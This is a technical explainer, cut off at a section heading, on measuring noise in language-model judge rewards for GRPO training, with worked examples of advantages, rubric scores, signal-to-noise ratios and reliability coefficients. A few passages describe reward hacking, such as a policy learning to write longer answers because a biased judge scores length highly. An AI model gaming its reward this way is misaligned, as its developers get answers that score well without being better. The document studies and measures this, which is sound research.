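# Noise in language-model judge rewards, and whether task-specific rubrics reduce it

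## How a judge's score becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it answer prompts, giving each answer a number called a reward, and adjusting the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For arithmetic and code, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with the known result or running the code against test cases.

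Many tasks have answers that no program can fully check. One example from the medical training data in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is too acidic) should receive in the first four hours. A program can check the calculation in the answer, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but not whether the answer explains why a doctor would start with only about 150 mEq, to avoid correcting the acidity too fast. A good explanation can be worded in many ways, and a bad one can contain all the right keywords. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training models for reasoning, drafting and research work, describes such tasks as having "no complete programmatic specification of correctness". Its developers use program-checked rewards wherever they can. For other tasks they use a judge,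 which is a language model that they prompt to grade the policy's answers.

### One training step with eight answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, turns grades into updates by comparing answers with one another. The method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

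$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the bicarbonate question and a judge grades each from 1 to 10. The invented scores below add up to 48, so the mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, so the variance is 32/8 = 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
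|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Score minus mean | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The update makes C more likely, and reinforces A, E and G a third as strongly. It makes B and F less likely. D and H have no effect because their scores equal the mean. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so even a good sentence in F becomes less likely. Clipping limits the update by removing the gain from moving an answer's probability too far at once, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

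An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Adding two points to all eight scores, or multiplying them all by ten, would leave the advantages unchanged. If all eight answers receive a 7, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

Near-ties are riskier than complete ties because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies whatever difference is left, including a one-point difference that the judge would not repeat. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) says that a reward that ties most of a group drives the advantages, and the group's contribution to the update, toward zero. With the formula above, that is exact only for a complete tie. If seven answers score 7 and one scores 8, the seven get advantages of −0.38 each and the eighth gets +2.65, far more than C got for scoring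 three points above its group.

### The same answer, graded twice

One answer applies the standard formula, works through the calculation to get 780 mEq, cites the patient's weight and blood values, and recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. It does not warn about correcting too fast.

A holistic judge receives the question and the answer and returns one number. In the holistic prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline, the only scoring guidance is that 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent. The prompt doesn't specify how far correct arithmetic makes up for a dangerous dose, so the judge might give the same answer a 7 in one call and a 4 in the next.

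A rubric puts that decision in writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which state each criterion as a yes-or-no proposition. Gunjal and colleagues' published rubric for the bicarbonate question is atomic. The table shortens its wording and adds plausible verdicts for the answer above.

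| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | no | 0 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | no | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted dose | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | no | 0 |
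| Pitfall: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | yes | −1 |

To turn the verdicts into a reward, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, divide the weighted sum of satisfied criteria by the sum of the positive weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. The answer earns 10/22, or 0.45. The denominator leaves out negative weights, so a perfect answer scores exactly 1. Gunjal and colleagues print a version that divides by the sum of all the weights, which here would give a perfect answer 22/21. They avoid this problem in their own weighted-sum runs by phrasing pitfalls as things to avoid and giving them positive weights. Within a GRPO group, the choice of denominator makes no difference because the eight answers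 share one rubric, so the denominator is a constant and cancels when the formula divides by the standard deviation.

The rubric shows why the score is low, but the score can still vary by chance. The fourth criterion requires the calculation to come before an adjusted dose. This answer includes the calculation but never adjusts the dose, so a strict reading gives "no". If the judge reads the criterion strictly on some runs and leniently on others, the reward varies between 0.45 and 0.32, a difference slightly larger than one point on a ten-point scale.

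Some judges receive the rubric but still return a single rating from 1 to 10, a format Gunjal and colleagues also tried. "Using a rubric" can therefore mean changing what the judge reads, how it reports its verdict, or both.

### Five quantities that go by the name of variance

Papers on judge rewards use "variance", and looser words such as "noise" and "consistency", for at least five different quantities. A change that lowers one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

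| Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | the call | the judge, its instructions, the answer |
| Presentation variance | wording, layout or order | the judge, the answer's content |
| Disagreement between judges | the judge | the answer |
| Between-answer spread | the answer | the judge, the prompt |
| Variation in final results | the judge used in training, or the training run | the training method, the benchmark |

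Judge noise can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most self-consistent judge on the benchmark MT-Bench, and it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 rounds of scoring on 29 questions with two small OpenAI models as judges. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the judges' own variability for the other 44.7%. A GRPO group holds answers to only one question, so the 55.3% does not measure training signal. Scores can vary widely between questions while barely separating eight answers to the same one.

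Having a judge grade the same text repeatedly does not reveal presentation variance. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 answers to group-travel queries and produced 55 variants of each, changing the order, formatting and phrasing but keeping the plan the same. They also had each judge grade the unchanged text five times. All the judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every exact repeat, so its judge noise was zero, but the variance of its scores across the reworked versions reached 1.72 in one condition, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. In training, the eight answers in a group differ in wording as well as substance, so presentation variance affects how their scores compare and looks like a difference in quality.

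The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a coefficient of sensitivity to prompt wording, where lower means steadier scores. For the fluency of summaries, the coefficient was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A training run normally uses the same instructions throughout, so this sensitivity biases the scores in one direction for the whole run and doesn't add random variation between calls.

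Disagreement between judges does not necessarily mean that the reward is noisy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade the same Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1000 and found a gap of 219 points between the harshest and the most lenient. A constant gap would not affect GRPO if one judge graded the whole group, because subtracting the mean removes it, but it would do damage if different judges graded different answers in a group. Judges also disagree about particular essays, and Sunkavalli's recalibration against human scores did not remove that disagreement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) treats low agreement between judges as a sign of high "reward noise". That label seems wrong for a run with a single judge, because the judge may score the disputed cases the same way every time and still be wrong about them.

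Training needs rewards that differ between answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this between-answer spread "reward variance" and prove, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that too little of it slows learning however accurately the reward ranks answers. Their lower bound on the time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount grows as the inverse cube root of the spread, so a thousandfold smaller spread makes the bound ten times larger. The proof assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the answer, with no judge noise, and that the objective does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. That division can scale up a small spread, but it scales up the noise by the same factor.

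The last row of the table concerns trained policies. Gunjal and colleagues write that rubrics reduce "performance variance across judge scales", meaning that policies trained with four different judges ended between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% with holistic scores. Those ranges are 2.9 and 3.4 points wide, and they don't measure how often a judge gives the same response the same score. Zhang and colleagues report a different kind of variation, between repeated training runs with the same set-up. In their least stable case, the standard deviation was 0.071 around a mean score of 0.400.

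Reducing reward variance can therefore help or hurt training. A judge that gives every answer a 7 has no noise, but a policy can't learn from its scores. The same is true of a rubric whose criteria every answer satisfies. The observed spread in a group doesn't show how much of it is noise because, as *Thomson* points out, it mixes stable differences between answers with the judge's own variability. In the worked group, the observed variance was 4. If regrading each answer had a variance of 1, roughly 3 would remain as signal. If regrading had a variance of 4 or more, the differences among the eight scores could be due to chance. The useful measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the between-answer spread divided by the judge noise.

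### Noise and bias

A high ratio still does not make a reward correct. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ for an answer as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the designers want, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ noise. Averaging many calls shrinks $\epsilon$ and leaves $B$ where it was.

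Suppose that answers D and H in the worked group each deserve a 4, but the judge gives them a 6 because they are long. With the correct scores, each would have an advantage of −0.69, and the update would make them less likely. With the biased scores, their advantage is zero, and averaging a hundred judge calls would not change that. This bias also counts toward between-answer spread, since long and short answers now have different expected scores. If the policy learns to write longer answers while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls, the result is reward hacking.

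Sunkavalli's essay study measured both the reproducibility and the accuracy of a judge's scores. One or two calls were enough for a score to reach 0.80 on a standard coefficient of reproducibility. But when compared with human scores, the repeated grades were less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of four English essay sets. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports separately how often three gradings match exactly and how well they agree with people. The *Thomson* developers use their noise test as a cheap first screen and have domain experts judge whether the scores track quality.

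The claim that "rubrics reduce variance" is vague. An experiment can test whether a task-specific rubric lowers judge noise, raises the spread between answers, or does neither, compared with a holistic score, and whether the policy improves. It needs one judge, a fixed set of prompts, and several answers to each prompt from the policy. The judge grades every answer several times with a holistic prompt and several times with a rubric written for the task. Adding a generic rubric separates the effect of task-specific content from the effect of splitting the grade into items. The experiment also has to train policies on these grades and score them with a grader not used in training, because Zhang and colleagues found that better judgments do not necessarily lead to better policies.

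## Measuring how much of a reward is noise

Calculating the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) requires two variances. An ordinary training run doesn't provide the data to estimate either one, because the judge grades each answer only once. Estimating them requires extra judge calls, preferably before training starts.

### Grading every answer several times

The procedure follows the screen that the *Thomson* developers run on judge rewards before training with them.

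1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that represents the training data, and reuse it for every version of the judge.
2. Have the policy write several answers to each prompt. A mixture of answers from strong and weak models would differ more than a real training group does, and would make the judge look better than it is.
3. Send every answer to the judge several times in separate calls, with the model, instructions, temperature and reasoning effort that training will use. Turn off any cache that returns stored replies, or the noise will come out as zero.
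4. Compute the variance of each answer's scores. The average of these variances is the judge noise.
5. For each prompt, compute the variance of the answers' mean scores. Average this over prompts and subtract the noise that remains in the means. The result is the between-answer spread.
6. Divide the spread by the noise.

With $P$ prompts, $N$ answers to each and $J$ calls per answer, let $\bar r_{p,i}$ be the mean score of answer $i$ to prompt $p$, and $s_{p,i}^2$ the variance of its $J$ scores. Then

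$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{p,i} s_{p,i}^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar r_{p,i}) - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}$$

Both variances divide by one less than the number of values, the usual correction for small samples.

Here are invented scores for four answers to one prompt, with three calls each.

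| Answer | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |

The judge noise is the average of the last column, 1.25. The four means have a variance of 2, but part of that is also noise, because even equally good answers would get slightly different means from three calls each. Averaging three calls reduces the noise to a third, 1.25/3 or about 0.42. Subtracting that from 2 leaves a between-answer variance of about 1.58, which gives an SNR of about 1.27.

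Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 1.6. This mistake matters more for bad judges. If a judge scores answers at random, the true ratio is zero, but the uncorrected ratio would average about a third with three calls per answer and a half with two.

*Thomson* calculates the same ratio in a different way. Because training uses one judge call per answer, it starts with the average variance a group would have if each answer kept one of its stored scores, picked at random. In the example, that variance is 2.83, the sum of 1.58 and 1.25. Dividing it by the judge noise, 1.25, and subtracting one gives 1.27 again. *Thomson* calls the square root of this ratio, 1.13, the SNR, so an SNR of 0.5 in *Thomson* corresponds to a variance ratio of 0.25, and an SNR of 3 to a ratio of 9.

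A single group is far too little data for a decision. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the SNR in the example runs from zero to about 23. If 50 similar prompts gave the same averages, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.9 to 1.8, but this would take 600 judge calls. The estimated spread for one prompt can be negative when the means are closer together than expected from the noise. Those negative values belong in the average over prompts, because replacing them with zeros would inflate it.

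In the example, the individual variances show that most of the noise comes from answer B. Reading the judge's three explanations for B may reveal which part of the instructions the judge interprets differently from call to call.

### Rejecting a reward before training

The *Thomson* developers compute the ratio whenever they change the judge model, its instructions, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria it checks in one call. They reject versions in which noise accounts for most of the apparent difference between answers. Based on these tests and expert review, they use small judges for simple tasks. They use a stronger judge only when rewriting the instructions and the rubric has not made the scores reliable enough.

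They describe the SNR as an imperfect diagnostic, but "empirically predictive of whether a reward subsequently improved during reinforcement learning". In describing the screen, they give no cut-off and no figure for how well the SNR predicted improvement. The finding is also about the reward, which rises when the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so it doesn't establish that a high SNR predicts better answers.

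For the same reason, they don't try to maximize the SNR. A judge that only counted words would have an infinite SNR, because its scores would have no noise. A low SNR is enough to reject a reward for a given policy and set of prompts, but a high SNR only justifies running the slower checks.

A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the judge may be erratic or the policy's answers may be so similar that even a careful judge would find little difference between them. Reporting the two variances separately would distinguish these cases, but many papers publish only a reliability coefficient, which combines them.

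### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it for medical measurements, where the "things" are usually patients. For a judge they are answers, and the formula is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}$$

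In the worked example, the intraclass correlation is 1.27/2.27, or 0.56, so 56% of the variance in a single-call group is signal. An SNR of 1 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and an SNR of 4 gives 0.8.

*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives a common set of labels for reliability values: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. It also warns that there is no standard acceptable value. The labels transfer badly to training because a clinician may act on a single measurement of a patient, while a policy update combines the scores of many answers and can tolerate more noise in each.

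Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same answer. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means two scores of the same answer differ as much as two scores picked at random. In the worked example, $D_o$ is 2.5 and $D_e$ is 5.09, which gives an alpha of 0.51. This alpha is lower than the intraclass correlation of 0.56, but the gap between the two measures shrinks as the number of answers grows.

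Alpha also works for yes-or-no verdicts, where it corrects for chance agreement, which plain percentages ignore. Suppose a judge finds a criterion met 95% of the time, and two calls on the same answer agree 90% of the time. Two unrelated verdicts would agree 90.5% of the time, since both would usually be "yes", so alpha is about −0.05. Zhang and colleagues make five calls for each verdict and report the plain percentage of the ten possible pairs that agree, so four "yes" verdicts and one "no" score 60%. On a criterion that nearly every answer meets, this percentage will be high even if the judge can't identify the answers that don't.

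The meaning of either coefficient depends on where the repeated scores come from. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models in German public administration, used judges from three companies to score the same 200 samples for each of several measures. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Over ten runs of one of those judges, the scores for a sample had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 across the three judges. Most of the disagreement that lowered alpha therefore came from judges applying different standards.

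Systematic differences of this kind also affect which formula to use. The version of the intraclass correlation given above assumes that the repeated scores are interchangeable, as they are when they come from repeated calls to one judge. If each column of the table belongs to a different judge, Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing two other versions, one that ignores constant differences in strictness between judges and one that counts them as error. A gap between the two results shows that some judges are stricter than others.

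### The same noise with a lower coefficient

Suppose the judge grades a second group of four answers. A and B get the same scores as before. C gets one point less on every call, and D gets one point more.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for C | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Scores for D | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Judge noise | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Between-answer spread | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| SNR | 1.27 | 0.20 |
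| Intraclass correlation | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The judge is exactly as repeatable as before. The coefficients fall because its scores now differ less from one answer to another. A reader who saw only the last two rows might wrongly conclude that the judge had become less repeatable.

Researchers who measure people know this effect well. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that a study can raise its intraclass correlation by recruiting participants whose ages differ more, without improving the scanner. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* discusses the reverse case, the "reliability paradox". Psychologists favour tasks that produce nearly the same effect in everyone because such effects replicate easily, but this uniformity makes the tasks poor measures of how people differ.

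*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) reports a similar pattern in language-model judges. Three small judges picked the best of five answers, repeating each choice 100 times. Their reliability was lower on reading-comprehension questions, where all five answers were usually correct, than on hard reasoning questions, where most were wrong. For Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 0.25, the reliability coefficient was 0.53 on the reading questions and 0.66 on the reasoning questions. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute the difference to the difficulty of choosing among several good answers. The coefficient doesn't separate the two variances, so the judges may also have been noisier on the reading questions.

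A coefficient of 0.17 is bad for training whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the noise is high, the designer can clarify the instructions, change the judge or average several calls. If the noise is already low and the answers look alike, steadier grading won't help much, but more varied answers, harder prompts or criteria that pick up differences the judge currently misses might. A useful report therefore includes the judge noise and the spread alongside any coefficient. It also includes repeat measurements taken during training, since the policy's answers to a prompt may become more alike as it learns.

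Pooling answers from different prompts causes the opposite error. Suppose the judge in the first group grades answers to many prompts, and the average score per prompt has a variance of 8. The intraclass correlation over all the answers would be (8 + 1.58)/(8 + 1.58 + 1.25), or 0.88. Within a GRPO group, every answer is to the same prompt, so the 8 does not count and the correlation is still 0.56.

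In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores. Only the other 26% came from differences between answers to the same prompt, and that included the judge's noise.

### Rewording an answer

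Repeated calls to a judge reveal only the variation that its settings allow. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that all three of their judges had a reliability of exactly 1 at temperature zero. They call this "fixed randomness" because the judge repeats one draw from its distribution, which doesn't make that draw more trustworthy. The measured noise in such calls is zero, so the SNR is infinite if any two answers get different scores.

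A more demanding test uses reworded versions of the same answer, as Zheng and colleagues did with answers to travel queries. The judge grades each version several times, and the calculation is the same as for the between-answer spread, with versions in place of answers. Suppose three versions of answer A get mean scores of 7, 8 and 5 over three calls each. The variance of those means is 2.33, and subtracting 0.42 for leftover noise gives a presentation variance of about 1.9. That is more than the spread of 1.58 between the four original answers. If other answers behaved the same way, much of the apparent signal in the group could come from wording.

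Someone has to check that the versions have the same content. A language model asked to rephrase a medical answer may drop a caveat, and a lower score would then be correct.

Another test varies the judge's instructions. Zhang and colleagues grade each criterion under strict, neutral and lenient decision rules and count how often all three give the same verdict. If the verdict changes, that suggests the criterion is unclear about how much is enough. For example, "explains the risk" doesn't specify how full the explanation must be.

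### Anchoring the scale

To check whether the scores mean roughly what the designer thinks they do, the judge can score two extra answers per prompt. An empty answer should get the lowest possible score, and a reference answer that an expert has written or approved should score near the top.

If the empty answer gets a 4 out of 10, the judge may be awarding points for criteria the answer can't have met, or the code that parses its replies may be filling in a default score. A low score for the reference answer suggests a faulty rubric or a judge that is unreliable on the subject. If the policy's answers regularly outscore the reference, a person has to read them to find out whether they are better or the judge is rewarding something the expert didn't value, such as length.

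The SNR calculation should exclude these anchors. Adding an empty answer scored 1, 1 and 1 to the first worked group would raise the SNR from 1.27 to 8.4, even though the judge would be no better at separating the four real answers.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. Landesberg included a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, and comparisons between it and an ordinary answer were almost always correct. But among the four ordinary answers, picking the one with the highest judge score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have.

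### Comparing scores with human experts

None of these tests shows that the judge gives better answers higher scores. To test this, the *Thomson* developers check whether differences in judge scores match the differences in quality that domain experts see.

The judge's scores have to be compared with the experts' within each prompt. The simplest method is to subtract each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlate what remains. In Landesberg's data, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the dataset's reference scores was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. The first figure was inflated because both sets of scores tended to be lower on the same prompts. Landesberg studied choosing the best of several answers and ran no training, but GRPO depends on the same within-prompt differences.

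Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers got identical scores. In a separate test, Landesberg showed the same judge both answers at once and asked which was better. When the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge chose correctly 78.5% of the time, so the scoring format had hidden differences that the judge could often detect.

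Noise limits how well single scores can agree with experts. Even if a judge's expected score tracked quality perfectly, the correlation between its single-call scores and the experts' scores could not exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation. That limit is 0.75 in the first worked group and 0.41 in the second. When agreement is poor, comparing the experts' scores with the average of several calls helps to show whether noise or bias is the cause. A correlation that rises towards the experts' level of agreement with each other suggests noise, while one that stays low suggests bias.

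*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* used 300 answers that a small GPT-2 model gave to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two judges that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded each answer three times with a generic rubric covering correctness, relevance, clarity and similar qualities.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
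| Average standard deviation over three calls | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Each judge's noise was less than half a point on a 100-point scale, so either would pass an SNR screen if its scores for different answers to a question typically varied by even a few points. But neither agreed well with the human raters, and the more repeatable judge agreed less. Neither disagreement among the raters nor answer length explains this. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, and controlling for length changed the judges' correlations with the raters by less than 0.03.

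The overscoring might do little harm in GRPO if it is the same for every answer in a group. The low correlations are more worrying, though they pool answers to different questions and so don't measure agreement within a group. They also varied greatly by task. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores had a 0.03 correlation with the human scores and Qwen's had 0.51, while both did fairly well on factual questions, at 0.59 and 0.68. These are small judges grading the output of a very weak model, so the figures are little guide to how a frontier judge would perform. They do show that a judge can give nearly the same scores on repeated runs and still judge poorly, and that the results of checking it on one type of task may not apply to another.

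Some researchers train models without making this comparison. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) lowers the judge's temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation, and uses the reward on held-out examples as its main check that the gains extend beyond the training prompts. It acknowledges that it has no measurements of the judge's agreement with people or of agreement between judges. The same judge setup grades the held-out examples, so a bias in the judge could raise both the training and validation rewards.

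Checking a judge against a second judge is cheaper than using human raters, but it is a poor substitute. In the study of local judges, LLaMA's and Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with people. Validating one against the other would have overestimated how well each agrees with people.

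## Why the same answer gets different scores

A judge can score the same answer differently from one call to the next, even with the same instructions and model. The score can also change when someone rearranges the answer but keeps its content. Five mechanisms contribute to these changes, and they need different remedies. Lowering the judge's temperature, the usual first step, directly reduces only one of them and can hide others.

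### Random sampling

A judge writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature setting, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and at zero the software always picks the likeliest.

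Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8. At temperature 1, the variance over repeated calls is 0.49. At temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.32, and at temperature 0 the score is always 7. Many judges write an explanation before the score, which adds another source of variation. One explanation may start with the answer's correct arithmetic and another with its missing safety warning. The rest of the explanation may then differ, and so may the probabilities for the score.

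In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended levels. This ranking was easy because the answers came from three widely separated levels and each mean combined five calls. Answers in a GRPO group are usually closer in level and get one call each. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

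*Rating Roulette* measured how repeatable three open-weight judges are by running each three times with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
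|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3's alpha of 0.56 on MT-Bench corresponds to the 61.3% rate of unanimous verdicts mentioned earlier. On a third benchmark, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, Qwen and DeepSeek had high alphas for coherence and factual consistency but very low ones for fluency. Their fluency ratings may be noisier, but alpha also falls when the answers differ less, so most of the summaries may have been about equally fluent.

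Judges can be much more consistent when they check facts. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, collected 9,045 answers from each of three models and had the judge GPT-OSS-120B grade each answer five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times. Some of this agreement may come from answers that plainly deserved a zero, since the three models' average scores were only 0.25 to 0.35 and the model with the lowest average had the highest agreement.

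Sampling noise is recognisable because it shrinks as the temperature falls. Sunkavalli measured it by comparing repeated essay grades at temperature 0.7 with repeated grades at temperature 0. Sampling accounted for most of the variance between repeats.

Turning sampling off doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate, though. On SummaC, the judges in *Rating Roulette* were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate without sampling than in an average sampled run. *Rating Roulette* concludes that greater repeatability comes with lower accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since each judge's drop was no larger than the standard deviation between its sampled runs.

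### Inference at temperature zero

Even with sampling off, identical requests often produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to how servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, that order can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

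A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other requests are waiting. The routines that run the model add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the text. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may then be different.

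Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them.

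A one-word change in a judge's explanation can lead to a different score. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four recent judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. The rate was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

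The disagreements were concentrated in close cases. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on about seven comparisons in eight. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, roughly what a seven-to-three or eight-to-two split would produce.

MT-Bench was closer to a training reward because the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Ayyagari counted how often two runs of the same judge disagreed about which of two models' answers scored higher, or whether the answers tied. On first-turn questions, the runs disagreed in 5.4% of cases for Gemini, 12.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 14.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Leaderboards can hide this instability because they average over many questions. With Gemini as judge, the top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs, even though individual verdicts changed. In GRPO, by contrast, a single score per answer determines which answers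 the update reinforces.

Ayyagari did not establish what caused the variation, but named batch effects as one likely explanation. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may have returned some stored replies. Dalerci and colleagues also found that scores varied when they ran a GPT-4o Mini judge ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. When Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade unchanged travel plans five times at temperature zero, the standard deviation reached 1.3 points on a ten-point scale in one condition (a variance of 1.77).

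If a judge's scores still vary at temperature zero, that suggests a problem with inference. A developer who runs the judge on their own hardware can test this by switching to batch-invariant routines. If the scores stop changing, the cause was numerical. Users of a commercial interface usually can't run this test, so they have to treat the remaining variation as part of the judge.

### Wording and order

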